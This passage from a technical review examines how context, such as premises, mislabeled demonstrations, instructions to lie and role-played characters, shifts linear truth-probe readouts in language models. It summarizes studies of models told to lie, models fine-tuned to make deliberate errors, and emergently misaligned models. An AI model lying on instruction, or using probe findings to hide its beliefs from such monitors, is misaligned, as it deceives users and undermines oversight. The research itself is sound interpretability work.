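| E1 | Any effect of a scrambled premise | Random letters in place of the description raise it to 0.65 | 0.15 / 0.3 = 0.5 |
| E2 | Any effect of an unrelated premise | A sentence about a street market raises it to 0.74 | 0.24 / 0.3 = 0.8 |
| E3 | Support from a premise that the prompt calls incorrect | The description "is incorrect", but the probability is 0.59 | 0.09 / 0.3 = 0.3 |
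| E4 | Any difference between calling the premise correct and incorrect | The two versions give 0.8 and 0.59 | 0.21 / 0.3 = 0.7 |

E3 and E4 reflect opposite ideas of what a model should do. E3 is zero for a model that accepts whatever the prompt says about the premise, while E4 is zero for a model that ignores this and relies on its own estimate of whether the premise is true. The two scores always sum to at least 1, so no model can get zero on both.

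### What relevant and irrelevant premises do

The next table gives results for logistic regression probes, each at its most accurate layer (between 15 and 23). The probability columns show averages for hypotheses that follow from their premises. Hypotheses without premises averaged about 0.50.

| Model and data | Premises in training | Premise "correct" | Premise "incorrect" | E1 (scrambled) | E2 (unrelated) |
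|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7b, EntailmentBank | No | 0.78 | 0.59 | 1.04 | 0.90 |
| 7b, EntailmentBank | Yes | 0.92 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| 7b, SNLI | No | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.99 | 1.11 |
| 7b, SNLI | Yes | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| 13b, EntailmentBank | No | 0.70 | 0.61 | 1.80 | 1.45 |
| 13b, EntailmentBank | Yes | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.48 |
| 13b, SNLI | No | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.53 | 0.76 |
| 13b, SNLI | Yes | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.52 | 0.73 |

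Relevant premises moved the readout in the right direction on average, even for probes trained without premises. Irrelevant text also moved it: an E1 of 1.04 means that random letters shifted the probability about as much as the real premise did. Training probes with premises roughly halved the errors in most cases. Part of that reduction occurs because the scores are divided by the premise effect, which was larger after this training. For Llama2-7b on EntailmentBank, the larger premise effect alone would lower E1 from 1.04 to about 0.7. The larger model was not consistently better.

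The probes are only part of the problem, because Llama2-7b's own judgments were just as easily disturbed. When Schouten and colleagues used the probabilities that the model gave to "correct" and "incorrect", E2 was 0.90 on EntailmentBank and 1.41 on SNLI.

Some of the irrelevant premises are not entirely irrelevant. A scrambled premise still ends in "is correct", and a model that tends to repeat itself may then favour "correct" for the hypothesis. The formula for p(H) doesn't cancel this effect, because repetition pushes the two versions in opposite directions. Comparing scrambled premises that end in "correct" with ones that end in "incorrect" would measure it. The unrelated premises in EntailmentBank are also close to the topic. For example, one premise for a question about the function of a tree's trunk is that bark protects the trunk.

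The two datasets differ most when the prompt calls the premise incorrect. In Llama2-7b, with premises in training, this removed about three-quarters of the premise effect on EntailmentBank but less than a quarter on SNLI. On SNLI, a description that the prompt calls incorrect therefore supports the hypothesis almost as much as one it calls correct. E4's reasoning would imply that the model is relying on its own estimate of whether the premise is true, but SNLI premises describe pictures the model can't see, so it has no basis for an estimate. More plausibly, the readout follows the overlap in meaning between the premise and the hypothesis and gives little weight to "incorrect". EntailmentBank's premises are facts the model may have learned, so a model relying on its own estimate would ignore "incorrect" there, but the word had a larger effect on EntailmentBank than on SNLI.

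Accuracy alone does not show how much a probe responds to premises. On SNLI, a reflection probe fitted without premises was 63% accurate but hardly responded to premises, because many of the labels can be guessed from the wording of the hypotheses. The best layer also depends on whether it is chosen by accuracy or by E2. For Llama2-7b on SNLI, logistic regression was 94% accurate at layer 21 and 93% at layer 12, but E2 was 0.72 at layer 21 and 0.61 at layer 12.

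In OLMo-7b, instruction tuning made the later layers more sensitive to whether the prompt called a premise correct. Schouten and colleagues suggest that such training makes a model more likely to represent earlier assertions as true, even when this contradicts its own evaluation of them.

### Moving a premise inside the model

These comparisons show that premises affect the readout of a hypothesis, but not that the premise's own position along the truth direction matters. To test this, Schouten and colleagues shifted the activations of affirmed EntailmentBank premises backwards along a probe's direction in layers 8 to 14 of Llama2-13b. They made the shift at the word "correct" and the full stop after it, and set its size to the distance between the average true and false activations. They then read the hypothesis along the same direction.

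Hypotheses that followed from the premises became less probable and hypotheses that contradicted them became more probable, as expected if the model now treats the premises as less true. Simple copying can't explain this, because a later token that merely inherited the change would move the same way in both cases. The largest effect was a modest drop of about 10 percentage points. Logistic regression directions had less effect than the difference of means or reflection. By comparison, with a difference-of-means probe at layer 17 of this model, replacing "correct" with "incorrect" in the premises lowered the probability by 28 points. The premise therefore seems to affect the hypothesis in several ways, one of which is through its position on the direction.

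### Demonstrations with wrong labels

A prompt can also contain falsehoods unrelated to the question. People often give a model several solved examples, called demonstrations, before the question. In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) studied what happens when the solutions are wrong. They used 14 text-classification datasets and swapped the labels consistently within each prompt. In an extra toy dataset, for instance, vegetables might all be labeled "sport". With 40 demonstrations, GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model from 2021, was 28 percentage points less accurate with wrong labels than with right ones.

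Halawi and colleagues used the logit lens to find where in the model wrong demonstrations reduce accuracy. This method applies the model's final output step to an activation from an earlier layer, giving the word the model would predict if it stopped there. GPT-J's accuracy in the early layers was similar with right and wrong demonstrations, then diverged between layers 13 and 14 on all but two datasets. After that point, accuracy with wrong demonstrations kept falling. The researchers then removed the later layers and got these average accuracies:

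| Model | Wrong labels, full model | Wrong labels, late layers removed | Right labels, full model | Right labels, late layers removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 37.4% | 47.7% | 65.5% | 64.0% |
| GPT2-XL | 42.0% | 44.6% | 54.2% | 53.7% |
| GPT-NeoX | 45.2% | 46.1% | 61.7% | 62.2% |

In GPT-J, removing only the late attention heads did almost as well (47.6%), while removing only the late feed-forward layers barely helped (38.0%). Halawi and colleagues identified five heads that attend to the labels of earlier examples from the same class as the current one. Switching these off closed 38.9% of the gap between right and wrong demonstrations, averaged over the 14 datasets, and did little harm when the labels were right. They chose the heads using only the toy dataset, so the heads' role carries over between tasks, though it may not carry over to every kind of conflict. *Taming Knowledge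 Conflicts in Language Models* (2025) reports that half of the heads that most strongly pushed the model towards the prompt over memory in one type of conflict had the opposite effect in another.

Late interference is also an incomplete explanation of the gap. Removing GPT-J's late layers narrows the gap from 28.1 points to 16.3, so more than half of it is already present by layer 16. In the other two models, removing late layers yields only a small gain.

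None of these measurements involves a truth direction. The logit lens decodes the label that the model is about to write, such as "positive" for a film review. Halawi and colleagues argue that this is more meaningful than a successful probe, since the model later decodes its own answer from the same direction. That is a fair point about answers, but for truth the results show only that a model can favour the right answer midway through its layers and still write the wrong one. They don't show that the model represents the demonstrations as false, or that its representation of the right answer as true persists to the last layer.

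### Truth probes after wrong examples

Bao and colleagues come closer to testing that. They also ran their MMLU test of truth probes in Llama-3.1-8B with five worked examples before each question. All five examples were correct in one version, while the last three were wrong in the other. The probes' AUROC was nearly identical in both versions, so they seem to classify the final question and answer, with the earlier ones serving as background. Bao and colleagues note that this agrees with Halawi and colleagues' finding that early layers are insensitive to false demonstrations.

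The two findings may agree closely, which would be bad news for anyone who wants a robust probe. Bao and colleagues read activations at layer 12, and Halawi and colleagues found that the effects of right and wrong demonstrations diverge at layers 13 to 17 in Llama-2-7B, an older model of the same depth. The probe may therefore be stable only because it reads activations before the interference starts. Three wrong answers to unrelated exam questions also give a model no consistent pattern to imitate, unlike 40 swapped labels. Repeating the test at every layer with consistently wrong examples would show whether the truth readout changes with the model's answer.

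This stability can coexist with the large errors that scrambled and unrelated premises caused, because E1 and E2 count every movement, including a shift common to all scores, which leaves AUROC unchanged. For example, if an irrelevant sentence raises every probability by 0.1 and the premise effect is 0.3, E2 is about 0.33.

### Newer models

Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, tested six models with up to 8 billion parameters. Each prompt gave eight demonstrations that all had the same label, such as "cat", followed by a description of a dog. Every model's accuracy fell to 12% or less. In Llama-3.2-1B, the logit lens favoured "dog" almost every time in layers 9 to 11, but never by layer 14. Liu concludes that the model encodes the correct answer and then overrides it, much as GPT-J seemed to.

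The evidence for the encoding is weaker than it looks because Liu scored only descriptions of dogs. A layer where the lens favoured "dog" for any input would also score 100%. The score also fell from about 100% to 49% with balanced demonstrations, which suggests that the middle layers may be biased towards "dog". Scoring descriptions of cats at the same layers would settle this.

Liu's other results suggest a different mechanism from the five heads in GPT-J. When the demonstrations used five different nonsense words as labels, four models put 42% to 67% of their probability on those words and less than 0.2% on "dog", even though the demonstrations gave them no single wrong label to copy. In Pythia-1B, replacing the attention outputs of three layers with those from a prompt with correct labels restored 98.4% of the lost probability, but switching off the heads that most promoted the wrong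 label did not help. The models seem to infer which words count as answers, which again has more to do with what they output than with what is true.

In *How Context Shapes Truth*, Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026) come closest to repeating the premise experiments. They told four models, with 3 to 12 billion parameters, to support or refute statements, with or without a relevant passage. For each statement, they subtracted the activation for the false response from that for the true one, then measured the angle between the vector they got with the passage and the one they got without it. The two vectors were nearly perpendicular in early layers and closest in direction in the middle layers, but never fully aligned. Passages that contradicted what the model had learned turned the vector more than passages that agreed with it. In the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B, a contradicting passage turned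 it 22 degrees further than random characters did, while an agreeing passage turned it only 2 degrees further.

These angles probably do not measure truth. The vector is "support" minus "refute" for a true statement and the reverse for a false one. Swapping the labels of every statement would flip the vectors both with and without the passage, leaving each angle unchanged. The experiment therefore shows that passages change how a model represents the choice between supporting and refuting. A direction averaged over many true and false statements would be a better test, because the instruction would cancel out.

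The readout and the output can also disagree in the opposite direction from the one seen in GPT-J. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) reports this for questions about cause and effect in which evidence in the prompt contradicts common sense. The readout from the activations follows the evidence, while the model's yes-or-no answer falls back to a weak or misleading response. So one can't assume that activations reflect prior knowledge while only the output follows the prompt.

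### One truth value or two signals

These results leave open what context does to the representation. The model may keep a single truth value for each statement and revise it based on the text. Or it may keep its original assessment and add a separate signal for what the text implies. A probe fitted without context can't distinguish these possibilities, because the original assessment and the separate signal agree in the data used to fit it.

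Suppose the text's verdict counts twice as much as prior knowledge. A model with a single value adds the two together, while a model with two signals stores them as separate numbers.

| Statement | The text implies it is | Single value | Two signals | Score of (1, 2) on the two signals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | 3 | (1, 2) | 5 |
| True | False | −1 | (1, −2) | −3 |
| False | True | 1 | (−1, 2) | 3 |
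| False | False | −3 | (−1, −2) | −5 |

A probe fitted without context would find the direction (1, 2). This direction ranks the two conflicting cases in the middle rows backwards, and so does the single value, so an inversion fits both accounts. A difference between true and false statements when the text denies both also fits both accounts, since the single value is −1 for one and −3 for the other. A probe for the original truth value, fitted on all four kinds of statement, can separate the accounts. With two signals, the direction (1, 0) ranks every case correctly. With a single value, no probe can rank a true statement that the text denies above a false one that it supports without also reversing the cases where text and fact agree.

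The test needs new facts, new texts, and both affirmative and negated statements. Otherwise the probe could succeed by detecting the association between "Paris" and "France", which might persist even after the model's verdict changes. Schouten and colleagues had much of the necessary data but fitted probes only to statements without premises or with affirmed ones. They found no layer in Llama2-7b where a probe was both accurate and unaffected by premises. This is some evidence against a separate record of prior knowledge, though a direction fitted on conflicting cases might still reveal one.

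Some evidence supports the existence of two signals. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) wrote persuasive prompts for false claims, such as that cakes bake at 450°F. Llama 3.3 70B used most of these claims in related tasks but often abandoned them when challenged, and they remained distinguishable from real knowledge in its activations. Training the model on documents that supported a claim produced more lasting changes and often made the claim resemble real knowledge internally. These results suggest that a prompt leaves the model's original assessment of a claim largely in place.

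The added signal could concern the text as a whole. In some of the small models that Ravfogel and colleagues trained, the last word of the opening fact encoded whether that fact was true, and the model then copied this information to the next subject. An activation can therefore encode the truth of an earlier sentence as well as its own. If this explains the errors with irrelevant premises, false premises should lower the readout more than true ones. But *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (Lampinen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that in Gemma 3, long conversations inverted the readout for questions on their own topic and left it mostly unchanged for general questions. A signal that affected every later statement equally would not fit this result.

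Even if a probe found both signals, that wouldn't show that the model uses them. To test this, researchers could give the model a passage that contradicts a known fact, then ask what the passage says and what is actually true. They would then change only the component that represents whether a statement is true according to the passage. If the model keeps two signals, only its answer about the passage should change. If it has revised a single value, both answers should change.

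## How instructions and assigned roles move truth readouts

A readout that tracks only truth should stay the same when a model is asked to judge a statement, ordered to lie or given a character to play. Unlike some premises, these instructions give the model no evidence about whether the statement is true. In experiments, their effects range from barely changing the readout to completely reversing it. One likely reason is that researchers read the activation at different tokens.

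### Asking whether a statement is correct

Poulis and colleagues tested the mildest framing in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They fitted some probes on bare statements, such as "The city of Paris is in France." They fitted others on the same statements with a question before and a cue after, as in "Is the following correct? The city of Paris is in France. Answer:" Each probe read the last token, which is the full stop in the bare statements and the colon in the framed ones.

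For simple facts about cities, the two directions were almost perpendicular. At certain layers, probes fitted on bare statements did much worse after the question. The loss was large and consistent for statements that require counting, such as how many of five listed cities are in Germany, and smaller for arithmetic. But probes fitted with differently worded questions agreed closely, even when one question asked for "TRUE or FALSE" and another asked whether the model was "able to evaluate" the statement.

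A question placed before a statement barely changes the truth direction at the end of that statement, and most of the difference from bare statements appears only where an answer is due. In a control experiment, Poulis and colleagues changed the colon in the final "Answer:" to a full stop, and the direction hardly changed. When they dropped the word "Answer" altogether, the probe read the full stop of the statement itself. The model had already read the question by then, but the direction was still closely aligned with the one from bare statements.

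The question affects transfer between tasks. At layer 25, a probe fitted on bare one-step equations such as "37 + 15 = 52" had a mean AUROC of 0.96 on statements about cities, and adding questions raised this to 1.0. Probes fitted on two-step equations transferred weakly without a question but reached 0.96 with one. Two control prompts kept the "Answer:" cue but replaced the question with random words or with "Read the following sentence". They also rotated the direction, but less, and did not produce the gain in transfer. In the Gemma models, the gain appeared mainly from counting tasks to simple facts.

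One explanation is that after reading the question, the model prepares a verdict at the cue, and this verdict is the same for a correct equation as for a correct statement about Paris. The agreement between the "TRUE or FALSE" and yes-or-no questions suggests a direction for assent in general, not for a particular word. But assent and truth coincide whenever the model answers honestly, so separating them requires a model that answers falsely, and Poulis and colleagues did not examine the model's answers.

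### Orders to lie

In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, Long and colleagues asked seven models to label statements "True" or "False" under three prompts. One described an honest assistant that must be truthful, one was neutral, and one described a dishonest assistant that must assess the statement incorrectly. The table gives the percentage of answers that matched the facts. CommonClaim is a varied set of claims written by an older language model.

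| Model | Affirmative, neutral prompt | Affirmative, told to lie | Negated, told to lie | CommonClaim, told to lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97 | 10 | 32 | 30 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 98 | 60 | 69 | 36 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 96 | 49 | 57 | 50 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 98 | 16 | 44 | 43 |
| Mistral-7B | 96 | 92 | 61 | 63 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 97 | 79 | 86 | 61 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 94 | 60 | 69 | 55 |

Most of the models follow the order to lie only partly, although Long and colleagues write that all of them follow it readily. A model that reversed every answer it knew would score close to 0%. Mistral-7B mostly kept telling the truth about affirmative statements. Gemma-2-2B's scores near 50% could mean that it lied half the time, or that it gave the same answer to nearly everything.

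They then studied the two models that best followed instructions, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, reading the last token before the answer. For each prompt, they trained new probes to predict the "True" or "False" output. The probes were accurate under all three prompts, with accuracy peaking near layer 14 of 32 in Llama and layer 21 of 42 in Gemma. They infer that the factual signal remains when the model is told to lie, and that later layers only select the opposite word.

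The probes can't support this inference. If a model perfectly follows an instruction to lie, its answer is always the reverse of the truth, so a truth probe with its sign reversed predicts the answer just as well. A probe fitted on lying prompts will therefore succeed whether the model stores the truth, the coming answer or both. Suppose true statements score 1 and false ones −1 when the model is honest. A new probe fitted on lying prompts works equally well whether lying leaves these scores unchanged or swaps them. Only the old probe, fitted on honest prompts and applied unchanged to lying prompts, can distinguish the two cases. Its AUROC is 1 if the scores stay the same and 0 if they swap. Long and colleagues fitted separate probes for each prompt and report no such test between prompts.

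Cases where a model disobeys an instruction to lie could also help show whether a probe uses something besides truth. Gemma-2-9B answered 44% of the negated statements correctly when told to lie, so reversing a perfect record of the truth would predict only 56% of its answers. A probe that predicted many more would have to use something else. This test works only if the probe's labels are the answers the model gave. The paper describes the probe's target in some places as the model's output and in others as the label the model was instructed to output, which is the truth reversed.

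### What shifts in the middle layers

Long and colleagues also used sparse autoencoders, which express each activation as a combination of thousands of features, most of them zero for any given input. They averaged the features over a whole dataset separately for the honest, neutral and lying prompts. In Llama-3.1-8B, the honest and neutral averages stayed close at every layer, with a cosine similarity above 0.95. The lying average moved sharply away from the honest one between about layers 10 and 16, both on simple city statements and on CommonClaim.

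Averages over balanced data can barely detect a reorientation of the model's truth axis, which is how they interpret this result. For example, a feature that is 1 for true statements and 0 for false ones under the honest prompt, and the reverse under the lying prompt, averages 0.5 under both even though it has flipped completely. The averages do detect a component that the lying prompt adds to true and false statements alike, such as a record of having been told to lie. The individual features that changed most fit this description, because they were active under one prompt and suppressed under the other. Comparing the difference between true and false statements under each prompt would test whether the truth direction changed.

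### Honest probes on a lying model

Campbell, Ren and Guo (2023), in *Localizing Lying in Llama*, had already run the missing transfer test in the 80-layer Llama-2-70b-chat. When told to lie, the model favoured "False" as its first word, partly because it tended to put filler before "True". Starting its reply with a phrase such as "Oh that's an easy one!" largely fixed this, and under the best lying prompts fewer than 5% of its answers were correct.

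Campbell and colleagues fitted probes on the outputs of individual attention heads at the last position under an honest prompt, then tested them under a lying prompt. In the early and middle layers, a fair number of probes transferred with accuracies of up to 90%. After about layer 23, the accuracy of many probes fell to as little as 10%, and probes fitted under the honest and lying prompts pointed in nearly opposite directions. The researchers suggest that the model first estimates whether a statement is true and then negates that estimate at around layers 19 to 23.

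An intervention supports the choice of layers 19 to 23. Replacing the attention outputs of these layers in a lying run with those from an honest run, over the last 25 tokens, raised the share of correct answers from 2% to 63%. Replacing only 46 heads, chosen using 50 scientific statements, raised it to 83% on scientific facts. The reverse replacement cut the honest model's accuracy from 96% to 19.5%. The same heads worked less well on other topics, such as inventions, where the lying model was right 40% of the time after the replacement.

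In these results, earlier layers carry a signal whose sign matches the statement's truth, and later layers carry one whose sign matches the model's answer. The later layers may still encode the truth, however. Just before the model writes "True" or "False", a head's output may concern only the next word, while the statement's tokens still carry its truth value. And because the model reversed almost every answer, an inverted truth signal would look the same as a signal for the answer at this position.

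### A model that errs without reversing

Errors that aren't exact reversals avoid this problem. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned eight models on 12 datasets each to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make a particular mistake when it contained Bob. In the addition task, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high. Alice and Bob both reject many wrong sums, so a probe for the truth and a probe for Bob's answer are no longer exact opposites.

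The probes were fitted on Alice's prompts, where the truth and the model's output agree, and tested on the items in Bob's prompts where they differ. An AUROC of 1 means that a probe follows the truth, and 0 means that it follows the output. In the middle layers the probes mostly followed the truth. In later layers they sometimes followed the output, much as in the lying Llama model. The best probing method recovered 89% of the gap in AUROC between the model's untruthful and truthful behaviour.

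In a harder test, Mallen and colleagues fitted probes only on Alice's easiest questions and tested them on Bob's hardest. The best probes had an AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.53 for a probe of Bob's answers and 0.87 for a probe of Alice's. Probes fitted on true labels from each context did nearly as well in Bob's contexts (0.862) as in Alice's (0.867), so most of the shortfall came from the transfer from Alice's easy questions to Bob's hard ones.

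This is good evidence that a truth signal can survive a change in the model's output. However, the models had at most 12 billion parameters and had learned one narrow mistake through light fine-tuning, which may have left the original computation of truth largely intact. The result might differ for a model trained at length to mislead.

Prompt wording also affected recovery. In Mistral-7B, mixing many prompt styles cut the average from 0.63 to 0.41, and ending every prompt with "Is the statement factually correct?" brought it back to 0.61. The gain came mainly from methods that learn without truth labels, which suggests that asking the same question every time helps more by reducing distracting variation than by strengthening the truth signal.

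### Finding a character's opinion

Methods without labels have a particular weakness when someone else's view is in the prompt. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, examined contrast-consistent search. For each question, this method minimizes

loss = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

where p⁺ and p⁻ are the probabilities the probe gives to the two proposed answers, such as "positive" and "negative" for a film review. The first term asks the two to add up to 1, and the second asks for confidence. Now take any yes-or-no property of the question, such as whether a random word appears in it. A probe that outputs p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 when the property holds, and the reverse when it doesn't, has a loss of exactly zero. So nothing in the loss favours truth. Which property the method finds depends on what stands out most in the activations.

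To test which feature methods without labels detect, Farquhar and colleagues added a sentence to film reviews saying that a character called Alice thought the review was positive or negative, with her opinion chosen at random. In Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, these methods predicted Alice's opinion accurately and the review's actual sentiment poorly. Logistic regression with labels still found the sentiment, so the opinion had not replaced it. In a subtler version, Alice gave wrong answers about companies in the prompt because she dislikes capitalism, but her opinion on the final text was not included. Almost half of the contrast-consistent probes, which differed only in their random starting points, gave her wrong answer on companies. Two simpler methods without labels mostly stayed correct.

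Farquhar and colleagues speculate that a capable model will represent the beliefs of many people, and that each person's beliefs will be consistent enough to be mistaken for knowledge. But they caution that their probes may not have found beliefs. In the first experiment, a probe could succeed by checking whether the word after "Alice thinks it is" matches the proposed answer.

In Mallen and colleagues' experiments, contrast-consistent search rarely followed Bob's errors, which seems to contradict this, but they fitted those probes only on Alice's prompts, where no rival opinion varied. When they fitted the probes on all the prompts, including Bob's, average recovery on Bob's hard questions fell from 0.54 to 0.15. A method without labels can therefore track truth under a new viewpoint, but it is prone to failing when its training data contains several viewpoints. Laurito and colleagues later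 proposed normalizing within clusters to address this problem. When Lampinen and colleagues retested contrast-consistent search in long conversations, it usually did worse than chance on questions about the conversation's topic and was not consistently reliable even on general questions.

### Playing a historical character

A role differs from an order to lie because the character may sincerely believe something false. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) used 15 personas: ten historical figures, such as Darwin and Marie Curie, and five general types, such as a Victorian spiritualist. For each persona, they wrote 240 statements that are false today, 120 that the persona would have believed and 120 that it would have rejected. For Darwin, the first group includes the claim that a "luminiferous aether" transmits light. Because both groups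 are false and cover similar topics, a difference in their truth readouts should reflect the persona's beliefs.

They gave Llama-3.3-70B its roles in four ways, from lightest to heaviest:

- a prompt that describes the character
- up to 32 biographical questions and answers that never name the character
- fine-tuning on 300 replies written in character
- character training, in which the model learns from a written account of the character's outlook and then from its own descriptions of itself in that role

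For comparison, the study included emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on narrow bad data, here bad medical advice, can make a model broadly harmful. The truth probes were built from Marks and Tegmark's statements. Each new statement was placed in the user's turn, and the probes were applied at its last token.

Prompting and fine-tuning both got the model to adopt the character. In identity tests, it answered as the character 100% of the time with the prompt and 98.4% of the time after fine-tuning, but only 50.4% of the time with 32 biographical examples.

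### A clear gap and a small shift

Sturgeon and colleagues first measured how much each role changed the probe's score for the two groups of false statements, and took the difference:

gap = (change for believed statements) − (change for rejected statements)

At layer 56 the gap was +0.86 for the prompt, +0.46 for the biographical examples, +0.93 for fine-tuning and +0.56 for character training. It was positive for all 15 personas under the first three methods. A positive gap doesn't require any score to rise, as the changes at layer 30 show, so it is not enough to conclude that the model came to accept what its character believed.

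| Statements | Prompt | 32 examples | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| False, persona would believe | −0.91 | −0.50 | −0.07 |
| False, persona would reject | −1.88 | −1.38 | −1.67 |
| True, persona would accept | −1.61 | −1.84 | −1.00 |
| Gap between the first two rows | +0.97 | +0.88 | +1.60 |

Scores fell for all statements, including true ones, but fell least for the believed falsehoods. Most of the drop was common to all statements, and a smaller part varied between them. The layer-30 figures need extra caution because the probe was built from plain text, and at layers 24 to 30 it no longer separated true statements from false ones when they were in the chat format. It still separated them at layer 56, with an AUROC of 0.92.

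The fine-tuned model also received the character prompt during the test. The prompt alone gives a gap of +0.86, so fine-tuning may have added very little to the fine-tuned model's gap of +0.93. Part of the effect also doesn't depend on the particular character. In a separate comparison, biographical examples from the matching persona gave a gap of +0.88, examples from other personas gave +0.67, and plain encyclopedia facts gave about +0.35. In Qwen3-8B, however, only the matching biographies gave a positive gap.

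The second measurement removes the common shift. For each model, Sturgeon and colleagues rescaled the scores so that the average false statement is at 0 and the average true one is at 1:

calibrated score = (score − false mean) / (true mean − false mean)

They also fitted a new probe on each fine-tuned model, in case training had rotated the truth direction. On this scale from false to true, persona fine-tuning raised the falsehoods the persona believes by only 0.05, to 0.43. Those falsehoods must therefore have started near 0.38, well above the average falsehood, perhaps because superseded science sounds plausible. True statements that the persona would accept were at 0.86. So the gap can be large in raw units even when the statements barely move on the scale.

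The next table compares these calibrated shifts with the model's behaviour in two tests. In one, the model had asserted a false claim and was then told that many experts disagree. In the other, it answered a further question whose answer depends on the claim.

| Training | Calibrated shift | Stood by the claim | Reasoned from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona fine-tuning | +0.05 | 14.2% | 34.5% |
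| Character training | +0.12 | 62.3% | 70.1% |
| Emergent misalignment | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The shifts aren't fully comparable. The +0.28 is for denials of atrocities and praise for those who committed them, not for outdated science. The paper describes the +0.124 for character training as a shift in one place and as the gap between the two groups at layer 30 in another. At layer 56 the gap is +0.20, but it falls to +0.04 with the original model's probe and calibration, and rises to +0.39 with the original direction recalibrated. Character training probably does move the readout, but the size of the shift depends heavily on the probe and calibration used.

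The result for emergent misalignment is more robust. For denials of atrocities, the original model's probe shows an even larger shift than the new probe (+0.48 against +0.29), while the readout for ordinary factual falsehoods hardly moved. But the models' behaviour doesn't always match the readout. Misaligned models also stood by false claims on harmless topics, where the shift was close to zero, so the challenge test may partly measure stubbornness.

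The experiments suggest that a prompt or a little fine-tuning can make a model speak as Darwin while Darwin's errors still score well below true statements on its truth readout. Heavier training can raise those scores further, but their average never reached "true".

### The user's statement and the model's answer

Lampinen and colleagues found much larger effects of role-play in Gemma 3 27B. They asked yes-or-no questions, half with "yes" as the factual answer, supplied each answer in the model's turn and read the activation at the word "Yes" or "No". They first told the model that it was "opposite day" and showed it two questions with reversed answers. The model's accuracy on general facts fell from 99.0% to 11.8%, and a probe fitted without the instruction gave inverted readings. They then fitted a new probe on examples from both settings to find a direction that works whether or not the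 answers are reversed.

Even with this probe, role-play inverted the readout for questions on the conversation's own topic. In one conversation the model comes to describe itself as conscious, and in another it preaches about chakras and ends up calling itself a god. The probe's accuracy on general facts stayed at 95% after each, but on questions about chakras it fell from 77.8% to zero. In a scripted argument between two copies of the model over whether they were conscious, the readout switched back and forth with the side the model was playing. Stories about similar subjects had much less effect, which suggests that playing a role matters more than reading about one.

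Role-play prompts inverted the readout in one study and barely moved it in the other. Much of this difference could be due to the token used for the readout in each study, and that explanation fits the experiments on milder framings.

| Study | Token read | Effect of the framing |
|---|---|---|
| Poulis and colleagues | End of the statement | Direction nearly unchanged by the question |
| Poulis and colleagues | After the "Answer" cue | Direction nearly perpendicular for simple facts |
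| Campbell and colleagues | Last token before the answer | Same sign as truth at first, reversed after about layer 23 |
| Mallen and colleagues | Last token before the answer | Follows truth in middle layers, sometimes the output later |
| Sturgeon and colleagues | End of the user's statement | Small shift under light role-play |
| Lampinen and colleagues | The model's "Yes" or "No" | Inversion on the topic of the role-play |

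The model does not need to represent its own reply at the end of a user's statement. The activation at "Yes" or "No", however, may well reflect whether that word suits the character. For an honest assistant, the suitable word is also the true one, so a probe can confuse suitability with truth. Fitting the probe on opposite-day examples removes one source of this confusion, but a character with its own opinions may introduce another.

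Position can't be the whole explanation, though. Ying and colleagues averaged over the model's entire reply, and their results with a user who expects falsehoods suggest that the readout of literal truth mostly kept its sign there. The model's replies in their study were complete statements, which are true or false on their own, while a bare "Yes" is true or false only as an answer to its question. Sturgeon and colleagues also say that their results hold when the statement is in the model's turn, which would count against an explanation based on whose turn it is, but the appendix they cite reports a different check, which tested whether fine-tuning rotated the probe's direction.

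The two studies also differ in what the context contains. The chakra and consciousness conversations assert the claims that the questions later test, while a prompt describing Darwin needn't mention the aether. Repeated assertion alone could move the readout, just as a premise can. The argument between two copies makes this less likely to be the full explanation, because earlier claims stay in the context when the model changes sides. However, the latest message always supports the side the model is then playing. Whether a model has conscious experiences is also far less settled than whether light needs an aether, and Lampinen and colleagues had to count one answer as factual, so their chakra conversation is the clearer case.

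Model size may contribute to the difference, but it probably doesn't explain it. Within the Gemma 3 family, the inversion was strongest at 27 billion parameters, somewhat weaker at 12 billion and almost absent at 4 billion. If Llama followed the same trend, its 70-billion-parameter model would show a strong inversion, yet prompting shifted its readouts only slightly. A direct comparison would test one model with the same characters and claims, reading each claim both when the user states it and when the model answers "Yes" or "No", with a separate probe fitted at each position.

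## How far concept directions are shared between languages

A truth probe fitted on English will eventually be used on text in French or Hindi. Language is a context in the same sense as a framing question or an assigned role, since it can vary while the facts stay fixed. Switching languages is a severe change of context because it changes nearly every token at once. Kretschmar objects that a "general" truth direction found in English might reverse on French text.

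### Offsets and interactions

The activation for concept c in language ℓ can be written as a sum of four parts:

h(c, ℓ) = m + a(ℓ) + b(c) + e(c, ℓ)

Here m is the mean over all concepts and languages. The language offset a(ℓ) is what the language adds to every activation, and b(c) is what the concept adds in every language. The interaction e(c, ℓ) is the remainder, which is specific to that concept in that language.

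Truth has only two values. In balanced data, b is therefore +k for true statements and −k for false ones, and the interaction is +d(ℓ) for true and −d(ℓ) for false. The mean true activation minus the mean false one is then

2(k + d(ℓ))

The offset cancels out, so only the interaction can change the direction that separates true from false within a language. The offset can still move the best cutoff.

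In a made-up example, true English statements lie at (1, 1) and false ones at (−1, −1). An English probe uses the direction (1, 1) with a cutoff of 0. The table shows how this probe performs in a second language.

| Second language | True | False | Scores | AUROC | Accuracy at cutoff 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as English | (1, 1) | (−1, −1) | 2 and −2 | 1 | 100% |
| Offset of (4, 0) | (5, 1) | (3, −1) | 6 and 2 | 1 | 50% |
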